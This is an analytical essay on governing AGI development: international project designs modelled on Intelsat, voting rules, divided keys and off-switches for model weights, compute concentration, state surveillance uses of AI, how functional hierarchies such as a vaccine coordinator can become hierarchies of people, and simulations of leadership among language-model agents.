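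Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that centralization is "probably net bad", but they were very unsure. Combining western computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to slow down near the dangerous stage, but it might also prompt China to combine its own. A single project would give thieves fewer points to attack but would be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and someone who thinks it is much higher could reasonably prefer one careful project to several hurried ones. They thought that how well governments ran either arrangement mattered more than which one they picked.

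They also suggested ways to limit a leader without a merger. One is to require the leading developer to sell its rivals a model trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best one. Effective computing counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Under this rule, rivals would stay at most about a year behind if effective computing grew tenfold in a year, and about ten weeks behind if it grew 100,000-fold. But a tenfold gap might still be dangerous, and a government would have to enforce the rule against the most capable company in the world.

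### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a single project designed to keep any one country from controlling superintelligence. The project is modeled on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built that network alone, but in 1964 it agreed to share control with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

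Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how Intelsat's members voted. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percentage points, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. After 60 days of deadlock, the requirement for a few of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

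New agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent. Both sides had foreseen something like this because they expected the US technical lead to shrink and Europe's bargaining position to improve. This history is encouraging for sharing control of a technology when its leader expects others to catch up, but a country whose AI was pulling further ahead every month would have less reason to honor a promise to renegotiate.

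The AGI version would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and ban frontier training elsewhere in their territories. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Countries that followed the rules without joining would share 10 percent. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote.

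The founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought calls this arrangement unjust but thinks it may be the only one Washington would accept. MacAskill and Hadshar also prefer a coalition of democracies because people there are less likely to support authoritarian rule. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

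Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the proposal as a work in progress that its researchers don't currently plan to pursue. Its main idea is to give allies real influence over a few important decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone, since they need only a simple majority. Major decisions include limits on the AI's constitution, the timing of a model's deployment and the release of its weights, and any change to the treaty. These need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

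If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. Suppose the eight other founders held equal shares. If five of them voted with the United States, they would satisfy the founders' rule but hold only 61.4 percent of the vote, and other countries would have to supply the remaining 5.3 points. The founders could pass a major decision without outside help only if all nine agreed.

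Company shares could upset this balance. The proposal doesn't specify whether non-voting equity counts toward the total. If that equity doesn't count, and companies buy the entire 23 percent, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. It then has a two-thirds majority alone, and only the founders' rule restrains it. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that rule, so in this case the United States could change the limits on the AI's constitution alone.

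The table assumes that every share votes and that the final treaty includes the founders' rule.

| Action | What it requires | Could the United States do it alone? | Who could prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | More than half the votes | Yes | Only the United States |
| Major decision | Two thirds of the votes and six founders | No | The United States, any four founders, or countries with more than a third of the votes |
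| Decrypting the model's weights | Six founders | No | Any four founders |
| Shutting down the data centres | One founder, if each has a working off-switch | Yes | Nobody |

Six of America's allies could decrypt the weights without the United States, because the decryption rule is based on the number of founders, regardless of their votes. But they could not lawfully release the model, because the United States could block that decision.

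A vote can prevent a change more easily than it can stop something already under way. If the founders approved a model and the allies later decided it was dangerous, the United States could outvote them on withdrawing it, leaving the off-switches as their only remedy.

The members would also have to agree on what counts as deployment. Intelsat for AGI includes deployment in its list of major decisions but doesn't specify whether internal use counts. An intelligence explosion would begin with internal use, as AI systems improved their successors, so the most important decision might not be classed as major. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a separate design, suggests requiring a supermajority of a board before the project uses a new model internally or resumes training after a pause.

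### Divided keys and shared off-switches

To stop one founder from taking the model, the project would encrypt its weights and divide control among all nine founders. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key so that a set number of holders together can recover it, but any smaller group learns nothing about it.

In a simple case, there are three holders, and any two of them can recover the key. If the key is 7, a computer draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. It gives each holder the height of the line at one point. The heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can redraw the line and find where it crosses the axis. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. For nine founders, the computer would use a curve that takes six points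 to redraw.

The protection weakens once six founders agree to run the model. Ordinary chips need the decrypted weights to run it, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. A government that seized a data centre while the model was running might be able to copy the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes ways to run a model only with every party's consent, including encrypted computation and secure chips, but lists them as unsolved problems.

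Another approach is to divide the model's parameters among countries. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, measured how much training it would take to restore a model with parts missing. The difficulty depended less on how many parameters were missing than on their type and location in the model. They thought splitting might be practical when training is very expensive. After a breakthrough, though, a country with half the chips and a superhuman research assistant might be able to restore the missing parts cheaply.

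Forethought included the off-switches in case the United States seized the data centres after creating AGI. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum version of the proposal, admits that Washington might not accept them. Washington would more readily accept a version in which each founder owned some of the chips and could destroy only its own. But if the allies owned half the chips and destroyed them, the United States would still have the other half, and it would make up the loss in a month if better algorithms were doubling what each chip could do every month.

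Founders can also use their off-switches when nobody is trying to seize control, either by mistake or to gain leverage. If each of nine founders had a 2 percent chance a year of doing this, the project would be shut down in about 17 percent of years. Requiring two founders to act together would lower that to about 1.3 percent, but would also slow the response to a real seizure.

Changing the AI's loyalties by vote would require six leaders to conspire. By MacAskill and Hadshar's method, if each leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to try, the chance that all six would is 0.2⁶, or about 0.006 percent. Seizing the data centres would take only one leader, so the voting rules provide very little protection if the hardware locks and switches fail.

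In the same forum version, the author has become more hesitant about an international project in general, partly because an intelligence explosion driven only by better software now seems likely to be milder. A milder explosion would leave the United States less able to escape its promises, but it would also reduce the need for such an unusual organization.

### Why promises weaken after a breakthrough

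In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They want to prevent a rival from attacking first out of fear, but the same problem affects any agreement that must restrain its strongest member.

They identify two reasons a promise might not last. One is a power shift, where a country gains so much wealth and weaponry that a penalty that looks severe today becomes trivial to it. The other is a type shift, where the people in charge change, or the same people come to want different things once they could dominate others, so a treaty may have to restrain a more ambitious leadership than the one that signed it.

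Damage to a country's reputation is a weak penalty here. Foreign governments can punish a broken promise only while they still have something the country needs. American voters might not want to punish their president for a betrayal that made the United States stronger. Expensive gestures of good faith made in advance don't help much either, because a government planning to break its word would make them too, to avoid an attack while it prepared.

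Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Intelsat for AGI would have a version of this, since half its computing power would be in other founders' territory.

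The penalty may still be too small. Suppose an American government valued dominance at 1,000 and the chips abroad at 50. The threat of losing the chips would deter it only if it put its chance of success below 5 percent. It might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to attack the host and the victim at once.

A stronger safeguard would be an AI that refused to help attack other countries, no matter who gave the orders. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that the United States had no secret model without this restriction, and each AI would have to pass the restriction on to its successors. A mechanism that ensured this could make a bad rule just as hard to remove.

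Patell and Guest are somewhat hopeful because rivals will probably be uncertain whether decisive superiority is possible, whether the United States is about to achieve it, and whether it would abuse it. A combination of imperfect measures might then prevent a war until other countries caught up. Intelsat for AGI could probably help if progress was gradual. After a sudden breakthrough, it would depend on off-switches that the United States has good reason to reject.

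### Central development with many brakes

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would centralize AI development even further but give many more states a way to stop it. It extends mutual assured AI malfunction, under which states disable a rival's bid for dominance. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier computing power at a few sites far from cities, starting with existing training centres. All research that uses more than a certain amount of computing power would have to take place there.

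The organization could use the most advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as developing safer systems and strengthening defences. Members would use its AI for approved tasks on computers it monitored and would share the resulting technologies. Its first government would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s, with a strong executive, a council of member states and a parliament that could dismiss the executive. Later, members would regain control of more of the computing power, under quotas that could reflect population and need.

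If a member broke the rules, the organization could cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Harsher steps would require more votes. Member states would also hold remote off-switches that a large minority of them, perhaps 30 percent, could trigger. As a last resort, any state with the means could bomb the computing sites, even if someone had captured the organization.

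With thirty equal members, any nine could shut down a dangerous project, so protecting it would take at least 22 governments. Under Intelsat for AGI, by contrast, the United States could keep an approved model running until someone used an off-switch. The low threshold would also let any nine governments seeking a better deal stop an AI that was useful to everyone else.

Large states would probably demand a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines a similar problem, in which states vote on rules built into AI chips. If a new rule needs 67 of 100 votes, a state with fewer than 34 votes cannot block it alone. The others could then pass a rule that slowed down only the chips or models that state used most. States might accept this risk if they were unsure enough about which of them the majority would turn against, but the United States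 and China could each guess that they would be early targets. Yet if the strongest member had a veto, the others could not use the system to restrain it.

If the members accepted these controls, a breakthrough would leave the strongest member in a weaker position than under Intelsat for AGI, because it would have little computing power outside the organization's control and its partners would share in whatever the new AI discovered. But the computing sites would have to be in some country's territory. If a host country seized one, withdrawing that country's permission to use the computers would not stop it, and the other members would have to rely on switches in the chips or on missiles.

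The last of these works only while other states can still threaten the host. The strategy's author expects that even the United States would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage, partly because undermining a nuclear force is harder than maintaining one. If that is right, missiles could restrain the strongest member long enough for others to respond. But MacAskill and Hadshar think a project with superintelligence might disarm its rivals quickly, in which case the other members could lose this final safeguard just when they needed it.

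Concentrating computers would also become less effective as algorithms improved. Suppose a dangerous AI takes a million chips to train today, and better algorithms cut that number tenfold each year. After three years it would take 1,000 chips, which would be much easier to hide. The organization could lower its threshold each year, but it would then have to inspect far more buildings.

It would also have to know what people were doing with finished models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping a model's weights at a few sites, since inspectors would otherwise have to find every computer running a copy. Protecting the weights against the most capable governments could take many years, so security built after a breakthrough would probably come too late.

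Governments would first have to be willing to join. Under the strategy, France, Britain and other European countries would announce in advance that they might respond to uncontrolled AI development with trade restrictions, sabotage and eventually missiles. The aim is to convince Washington that cooperation is safer. But the threats could start the kind of crisis the organization is supposed to prevent, and the strategy's author is unsure whether the strategy as a whole would do more good than harm.

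### Citizens and their own government's AI

Off-switches held by governments protect governments from one another, but they give citizens no way to stop an AI that runs the police. A federation of national AIs has the same weakness, because a minister's power to disconnect the country from the federation doesn't let a family disconnect from a national AI that checks its tax returns, welfare payments and movements.

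A federation of thirty national AIs may look decentralized even though most of its citizens deal with only one of them. If each government replaced competing suppliers with a national system, it would remove rivals, outside experts and alternative services within its borders. Hadshar and Davidson feared these losses from a single Western project, and here they could occur in thirty countries. A government can use one AI for joint work with other states and still let several suppliers serve its people, but a federation's structure doesn't require this.

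Existing systems show that the danger exists in democracies as well as dictatorships. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six state uses of AI from conception to current operation: licence plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, a Dutch system called SlimmeCheck, Israel's Lavender, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. The researchers found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two.

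Sania and colleagues compared surveillance and policing systems. Some used data that governments had collected for administration for policing or political punishment, and some identified members of vulnerable groups. Rules requiring human oversight also failed when the people using a system didn't follow them. The comparison shows that elections alone don't prevent abuse, but it can't show how common abuse is because it includes only systems with enough public documentation to study.

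They also found that neither centralized nor fragmented systems were safe. Security agencies and armed forces often ran centralized systems without formal oversight. In fragmented systems, responsibility was so divided that it was hard to hold any party to account. A federation could combine the two problems. If an AI wrongly barred someone from travel during an epidemic, the national ministry might say that the coordinator had supplied the warning, while the coordinator might say that the ministry had made the decision.

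More capable AI could also weaken the practical reasons rulers have for respecting their people. Governments have long needed citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Rulers who live off oil revenue already depend less on taxpayers, and a government with an AI workforce and automated security forces might depend even less on its citizens. Competition between national AIs could make this worse, since a country that stopped for public debate might fall behind one that let its AI decide.

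Laws written for human armies may miss some of these changes. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 American bill that would have required the president to consult Congress on significant armed conflicts. The bill defined these as combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An attack by automated weapons could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Congress never passed the bill, but a new law with the same definition would not require the president to consult Congress about such an attack.

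MacAskill and Hadshar prefer governments to companies as the builders of AGI because they consider democracy the best method yet tried for controlling political power. One reader replied that nobody has tried democracy when elected officials could seize so much power so quickly. The reader suggested training AI across many small computers with different owners, but accepted that this may not be possible yet.

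A single global AI might protect people from a cruel national government, but only by overruling it, and those people would then need protection from whoever controlled the global system. In a federation, someone persecuted by one national AI may at least be able to flee to a country with a different one, and foreign experts who don't work for the same authority can examine the evidence.

Other members could also refuse to share models or personal data with a government that used them against its own people. Cutting that government off completely would be harder, because they would still need its case counts in an epidemic. They could keep exchanging warnings with it while withholding surveillance tools, as long as the federation had kept the warning system separate from those tools from the start.

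## How a hierarchy of functions turns into a hierarchy of people

Keeping an epidemic warning system separate from surveillance tools is hard because governments tend to give more work to a system that has done one job well. The people who run it may then gain power over everyone who relies on it, even if its designers only meant to put tasks in a sensible order.

### Ranking tasks and ranking people

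The economist Herbert Simon's definition of "hierarchy" doesn't require anyone to be in charge. *Complex systems* (2011) quotes his description of a hierarchic system as a set of connected subsystems, each also hierarchic, down to some lowest level. Governments and universities fit this definition, but so does a biological cell.

In such systems, the links inside each part are generally stronger than the links between parts. Simon called this near decomposability, and it can make large problems manageable. *The Architecture of Complexity*, a set of university notes on Simon's ideas, gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tried combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicked at the right setting, the thief could find the settings one at a time, in about 500 attempts.

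A functional hierarchy of AIs would divide work in a similar way. A system that allocates vaccines among countries has a wider task than one that schedules appointments in Lusaka, so it sends the Lusaka system a delivery date and leaves the scheduling to that system. If the allocation system had to approve every appointment, a delay there would hold up every clinic.

A social hierarchy is a relation between people. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks it consists of unequal power, authority or regard, according to *The Pecking Order* (2024), a review of his book of the same name. Officials who can delay another country's vaccine have power over its people. If that country's ministry routinely does what those officials tell it, they also have authority over it. Regard is unequal if the world treats a death in one country as more important than a death in another.

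Kolodny doesn't find all such inequalities objectionable. A flight attendant can order a passenger to sit down, but only on the plane and only about a few matters, and the passenger soon gets off. Inequality is worse when it lasts, covers much of life and can't be escaped. Valliere argues in *Hierarchy and Anarchy* that unequal power and authority create a hierarchy whether or not anyone recognizes it. A country whose requests always went to the bottom of a hidden queue would have grounds for complaint even if its government never found out.

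Kolodny holds in *Replies* that only individual people can be one another's inferiors. An AI that takes instructions from another AI therefore can't complain of being made its inferior, and the instructions alone don't put any person beneath another. But they may do so if officials in Geneva can change them and officials in Lusaka can't. Equality among AIs doesn't ensure equality among people either, since thirty national AIs might have equal votes while one government controls the computers they all run on.

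Kolodny also considers inequalities that come from a shared framework rather than one person's orders, and suggests two remedies. People could have equal influence over the framework, or change it so that it gives nobody greater power, authority or unmerited regard. For a vaccine coordinator, this would mean giving every country an equal say in its rules, or leaving its operators so little discretion that it hardly matters who they are.

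### Administering things instead of governing people

Some nineteenth-century thinkers hoped that the administration of things would one day replace the government of persons, so that managing society's common business would involve no power over people. *The Administration of Things*, a history of the phrase, traces the idea to an essay that Auguste Comte wrote at the request of the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon and published in 1822, though writers usually credit Saint-Simon. Comte expected experts to discover the laws of social development, which would leave rulers nothing to decide arbitrarily.

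Friedrich Engels gave the phrase a different meaning. In *Anti-Dühring*, he argued that the state exists to keep an exploited class under control. Without classes, it would have nobody to control, and its only remaining work would be managing production. Comte had wanted experts to take charge, but later Marxists expected everyone to take part. In 1920 Bukharin and Preobrazhensky predicted that bureaucracy would disappear once all healthy adults took turns at administration.

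Saint-Simon's own plans were much less egalitarian than the phrase suggests. Engels pointed out in *Socialism* that they included a "rigidly hierarchic" new religion and had bankers direct production through credit. Hal Draper, a later socialist critic, thought Saint-Simon really meant to administer people as if they were things.

The hope assumes that people agree about ends. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin said in a 1958 lecture that when they do, the only questions left are about means, which experts or machines can settle. Asteroid deflection comes close to meeting this condition, because almost everyone wants the asteroid to miss, but sharing out a scarce vaccine does not, because people disagree about who should get it first.

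Suppose a coordinator has a million doses. Sending them all to a country with an older population would prevent 2,000 deaths, and each person saved would live another 8 years on average. Sending them all to a younger country would prevent only 800 deaths, but each person saved would live another 40 years on average. If the benefits are proportional to the doses, three reasonable rules for allocating them give three different results.

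| Rule | Who gets the doses | Deaths prevented | Years of life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the most deaths | The older country | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Save the most years of life | The younger country | 800 | 32,000 |
| Give equal shares | Half to each | 1,400 | 24,000 |

Better data could make these figures more accurate, but it wouldn't show which rule is right. The doses are things, but whoever picks the rule decides which people are more likely to die. The French sociologist Raymond Aron went further and argued that anyone who wants to administer all objects must control all individuals. That seems too strong for a vaccine, which a coordinator could deliver without policing patients. It would be more accurate for a system that tried to stop an epidemic by managing travel, work and schools.

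### Consulting an expert and obeying one

In his 1870 text *What is Authority*, the Russian anarchist Bakunin accepted expertise but not rule by experts. He would consult a cobbler about boots and an engineer about railways, compare several opinions, and follow the one that seemed most accurate, but he would let nobody impose an answer on him. People would take turns directing and following one another, and no one's authority would be permanent.

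Bakunin then imagined an academy of the best scientists writing a society's laws purely out of love for the truth. He still rejected it, for three reasons. Science is always incomplete, so forcing life to fit its latest findings would do harm. People who obeyed laws they didn't understand would lose the ability to think for themselves. The academy would also become corrupt and try to stay in power by making society "ever more stupid and consequently more in need of its government."

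A global AI could correct its mistakes faster than an academy, which weakens Bakunin's first reason. His other two reasons have little to do with how good the science is. If a ministry follows an AI for years without understanding it, accurate advice may even make the problem worse, because it gives the ministry no reason to learn.

Bakunin could ignore one cobbler and hire another without taking anyone else's boots. But if two countries follow different experts on vaccines, both may claim the same million doses, so someone has to make a decision that binds them both.

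Engels, in *On Authority*, made this kind of argument against the anarchists in 1872. Cotton has to go through at least six operations before it becomes thread, so the workers in a mill must agree on their hours and then keep to them, even if they own the mill. On a ship in danger, everyone's life may depend on instant obedience to one person. Engels mocked anarchists who accepted this but said they were giving their delegates a "commission" and not authority, because he thought they had changed only the name.

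Engels and Bakunin were partly arguing about different things. *Didn't Engels refute anarchism in his essay "On Authority"?*, an anarchist reply, argues that they used the word "authority" differently. Engels included any case where one will prevails over another, even a majority vote. Bakunin mainly attacked privileged, official authority, though he rejected elected legislatures too. Engels also wrote that he could come to terms with anarchists who would limit authority to what production makes unavoidable.

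That limit suggests a way to divide the work. Governments could vote on a rule for allocating doses, and several independent AIs could calculate how many each country should get under it. The result would bind everyone, but no expert would have chosen the rule. Bakunin would probably have objected to the vote, but without some binding decision the best-armed or richest country might take the doses.

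### From servant to master

Engels also explained how an office that serves people can end up ruling them, which is hard to reconcile with his hope for a harmless administration. He wrote that early farming communities chose individuals to settle disputes and look after water supplies, and supervised their work. As communities grew and came into conflict, these offices became hereditary and harder to do without, until the servant "changed gradually into the lord." Despots in Persia and India knew that they were responsible for maintaining the irrigation on which farming depended.

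Engels thought modern industry could end this pattern by giving everyone enough free time to take part in public affairs. AI might free far more time, but people would have to spend some of it learning how their institutions worked.

Engels wrote that he didn't need to examine exactly how the servant became the lord. The sociologist Robert Michels, who had been active in Germany's Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, explained much of this in a book from around 1911. *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966), a set of extracts from that book, describes how parties and unions that believed in equality came under the control of a few leaders.

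The process begins with delegation, because ten thousand people can't meet whenever a decision comes up. Italian farm workers at first kept tight control over their delegates. A league's chief needed four fifths of the votes to be elected, and its representative needed written permission from every member before negotiating with employers. Members could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that each of them could learn bookkeeping and be ready to take over.

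As the work got more complicated, organizations wanted trained officials, and the German socialists opened a school for them in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the movement or got jobs in it right after the course, and the other 40 went back to manual labor. The new officials learned to control meetings, phrase questions to suit themselves and avoid awkward subjects.

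Members could still dismiss their leaders but rarely did, because they had nobody to replace them. In 1906, 24 of Italy's 27 socialist deputies resigned after a disagreement with ordinary members about a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three, which left the deputies stronger than before. Michels concluded that organization leads to oligarchy.

Michels called this a law, but his evidence is too selective to support one. It comes mostly from European socialist parties and unions, and he fills the gaps with generalizations about the German character and the incompetence of the masses. But even Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) grants that large parties, at least, tend to fall under the control of their professional staff. Michels himself thought members could replace one group of leaders with another, and education made people better at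 keeping leaders in check.

Michels's argument could apply even to an AI with no desire for power. He thought oligarchy arose mainly because organizations could not do without their leaders, and such an AI could be just as hard to do without. The people who controlled it would then have the same advantage as the party officials Michels described.

### How a vaccine coordinator could gain power

Suppose thirty governments create a coordinator to share out a scarce vaccine. At first it receives weekly case counts and applies a rule the governments chose. A sensible government might accept each step.

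The coordinator could allocate doses better if it knew more, so it asks for hospital occupancy, then cold-storage capacity, then the movements of infected people. It soon becomes the only body that can see what is happening in all thirty countries. Each government has its own records and a summary of everyone else's. A minister who suspects that a neighboring country has exaggerated its needs has no way to check, much as Michels's party members had only summary reports.

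The staff who prepare the governments' meetings also gain agenda control, the power to decide which options others get to consider. Suppose the governments are choosing among the three allocation rules above, and they form three blocs of ten countries:

- Older countries prefer the rule that prevents the most deaths, then equal shares, then the most years of life.
- A second bloc prefers equal shares, then the most years, then the most deaths prevented.
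- Younger countries prefer the most years, then the most deaths prevented, and consider equal shares wasteful.

The governments vote between two of the rules, then between the winner and the third. Every vote ends 20 to 10, but the order of the votes determines the final winner.

| First vote | Winner | Its opponent in the final vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares or most years | Equal shares | Most deaths prevented | Most deaths prevented |
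| Most deaths prevented or most years | Most years | Equal shares | Equal shares |
| Most deaths prevented or equal shares | Most deaths prevented | Most years | Most years |

If every government votes for what it honestly prefers, the staff can get whichever rule they want by arranging the order of the votes, without hiding any information or casting a vote themselves.

Meanwhile, governments come to depend on the coordinator. Its forecasts are better and cheaper than their own, so they stop paying for separate ones. When some governments propose a reform, the operators warn that it would interrupt deliveries. The warning may well be true, but it also pressures those governments to back down, much as a party leader's threat to resign pressures party members.

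Control of resources makes the coordinator much stronger. A single buyer can get a lower price for thirty countries, so the countries let the coordinator sign the contracts and hold the reserve stock. They also let it withhold doses from members that send their data late. In a fast-growing epidemic, a two-week delay in doses would be a serious punishment. The coordinator's operators could use the same threat to make a government reopen its border or support them in a budget dispute.

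In the last step, members lose the skills they would need to replace the coordinator. If a health ministry has 40 allocation specialists and a quarter of those remaining leave each year without being replaced, it will have fewer than ten after five years. The government would still have the right to withdraw, but little ability to handle allocation itself.

A ranking of countries by function can become a ranking of peoples. The coordinator might measure how much vaccine each country wastes only to set the size of its shipments. If lenders and newspapers began to quote that figure as a measure of national competence, a shortage of freezers could damage a whole people's reputation.

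A single global AI would start closer to a hierarchy of people, because its operators would probably control the information and much of the money. A federation's members would have more opportunities to stop such a hierarchy from forming. But they would have to refuse help that was useful at the time, and the coordinator would probably ask for more authority during an emergency, when refusing is hardest.

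### Would capable AIs need dominance?

AIs might organize themselves differently from people. John Wentworth, in *Three Notions of "Power"*, distinguishes dominance, which makes others back down, from bargaining power and from the ability to get what one wants. In 1774 Louis XV of France died of smallpox despite his great wealth and authority. The same year, an English farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his family by infecting them with cowpox.

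Wentworth suggests that dominance evolved as a simple way for animals of limited ability to avoid harmful fights, and that much more capable agents, including future AIs, would not rely on it heavily. In the comments on the post, Wentworth adds that a hierarchy slows down when everything depends on the attention of whoever is at the top. Prices coordinate large groups better if the work divides into standard parts. An AI that could keep track of everything might do all the work itself, without subordinates.

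One reader replied that dominance underlies defense, law and taxes, so it will stay important however intelligent the agents are. Another answer was that a single authority could enforce contracts without further ranks beneath it. Nobody has tested this suggestion on AIs of the kind Wentworth has in mind.

Even if AIs have no desire for dominance, the people who own and run them might. Wentworth thinks humans seem to want dominance almost for its own sake. A minister who enjoys being obeyed could use an AI to monitor officials and punish the disobedient, even if the AI itself has no such desire.

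People can also be unequal without any display of dominance. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to the fifteenth-century Chinese emperor Zhu Di, but often went home with gifts worth more than those they had brought. By contrast, a vaccine coordinator could treat every government courteously while its operators used control of the supply to win concessions. In Kolodny's terms, this would still be an inequality of power.

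### A working test

These arguments suggest four conditions that a coordinator's authority should meet to remain functional, though none of these writers proposed the combined test. The first, a limit on scope, comes from Simon's separable parts and the limit Engels was willing to accept. The second comes from Bakunin's practice of comparing experts, and the third from Michels's account of recall rights that nobody could use. The fourth draws on Kolodny's view that inequality is less objectionable when it stays within a narrow area.

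| Condition | What it requires of a vaccine coordinator | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to the task | It allocates doses under a rule that governments chose | It begins to set school or border policy |
| Contestable | Members can check its data, compare its plan with others and appeal to a separate body | Only its own staff can check its figures |
| Revocable | Members can replace it by a set date, and have the people and machines to do so | Members have the right to dismiss it but nobody to take over |
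| Not transferable to other matters | Its operators cannot use doses to gain influence elsewhere | A country loses vaccine because of a trade dispute |

The last condition is stricter than a limit on what the coordinator may decide. Even if the coordinator made no decisions about trade, its operators could still threaten to slow a delivery to win a trade vote.

Michels warned that laws against oligarchy tend to weaken before the leaders do, so a treaty that contains all four conditions is not enough, and recent practice would be a better guide. If no member has overturned a decision in five years, the coordinator may be very good, or the appeals may be useless. Governments could find out which by submitting a few cases with deliberate errors. Their own staff could also make one real allocation during the yearly test of working without the federation, for the same reason that the Italian farm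 workers wanted every member to learn bookkeeping.

Contesting a decision takes time, which an epidemic may not allow. A coordinator with a million doses could send out 900,000 at once and keep 100,000 for countries that win their appeals. Holding doses back would make some people wait longer for protection, so the reserve should be smaller when the disease is spreading fast. In an extreme emergency, members might have to obey first and appeal later, but the coordinator's power to require this should end when the emergency does.

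Each national ministry's own system would have to meet the same four conditions, with patients and local clinics able to challenge its decisions. Otherwise a ministry could use the doses to reward its supporters.

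## Whether working hierarchies have stayed functional

Nobody has run an AI vaccine coordinator long enough to learn whether its authority would stay limited to vaccines. The nearest evidence comes from simulated groups of AI agents, where researchers can watch ranks form, and from international systems that people have run for decades.

### Eighteen agents without a leader

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a village of 18 language-model agents over 30 rounds. Twelve agents belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no family. In each round, agents that rated one another as close formed communities, gave speeches and discussed how to divide the work of making three goods. An agent could propose a work plan for itself and up to three others. Nobody voted or gave orders, and each agent chose its own work. Each community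 then pooled its output and shared it out.

The researchers measured an agent's authority by how closely other agents' final choices matched its proposals for them. Authority became and stayed unequal, and the best predictor of it was how often an agent made proposals to others. An agent that was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above average in proposals was about 0.82 standard deviations higher in authority when all the agents had the same skills, and 0.78 higher when each group specialized in a different good. Adding this kind of behavior to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from about 10 percent to about 70 percent. Accumulated wealth and the complexity of an agent's speeches had no clear effect of their own.

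This resembles the control over the agenda that a vaccine coordinator's staff could gain by arranging the order of votes. Helpful work earned much less authority. Agents that changed their own jobs to fill gaps in the community's production gained no authority from it when skills were equal, and only a little (0.08) when skills differed.

Ji and colleagues defined authority so that an agent that proposes nothing to others scores zero, which explains part of the link between proposals and authority. The gap in authority lasted, but in a further analysis, an agent's past authority did not reliably predict its later authority. The experiment is therefore better evidence that inequality lasted than that the same agents stayed on top.

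In the version where skills were equal, agents with a family tended to have more authority the closer they were to others, apparently because they made more proposals. This pattern disappeared when the groups had different skills and needed one another's goods. If national AIs behaved similarly, old alliances might matter less in a federation where each member contributed something the others lacked.

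However, Ji and colleagues had built the agents with emotions and social identities. Each agent judged the others' actions emotionally and morally, then updated a score for how close it was to them. When the researchers removed these features, average authority fell by 70 percent with the main model, DeepSeek-V3, and by 39 percent with a Gemini model. They also report a 70 percent fall for a GPT model, but almost all the figures in that comparison are identical to DeepSeek's, so it is safer not to count it as separate confirmation.

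Without these features, the DeepSeek agents directed 14 percent of their proposals at others, down from 44 percent. The result therefore doesn't show that every AI team forms a hierarchy. A national AI that plans vaccine deliveries, for example, would have no obvious need for features such as a family.

### Leaders that change with the task

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three agents, which had no language or emotions, to push a box past obstacles to a target. They measured how much each agent's actions depended on the positions and speeds of the other two. They counted an agent as the leader if the others responded to it more than it responded to them, by a wider margin than for any other agent.

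In one run of 50 steps, Agent 1 started nearest the box and led for the first 12 steps, while the team pushed the box straight ahead. Agent 2 led for the next 26, while the team steered the box through a gap, and Agent 1 led again for the last 12. When the researchers moved the target to the other side, Agent 3 led during the turn instead.

This is close to a functional hierarchy, because the lead passed to whichever agent was best placed for the next part of the job. But Chen and colleagues then retrained the team from six random starting points, and in three of those runs Agent 1 led throughout. The task and rewards were the same each time, so whether leadership moved with the task or stayed with one agent depended on the agents' random initial settings.

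The method was almost bound to find a leader, because the three agents' scores always add up to zero, so one is nearly always highest. The useful finding is that the leader sometimes changed and sometimes didn't. Anyone testing a team of national AIs would need to repeat the test many times, because a healthy rotation of leaders in one run could be luck.

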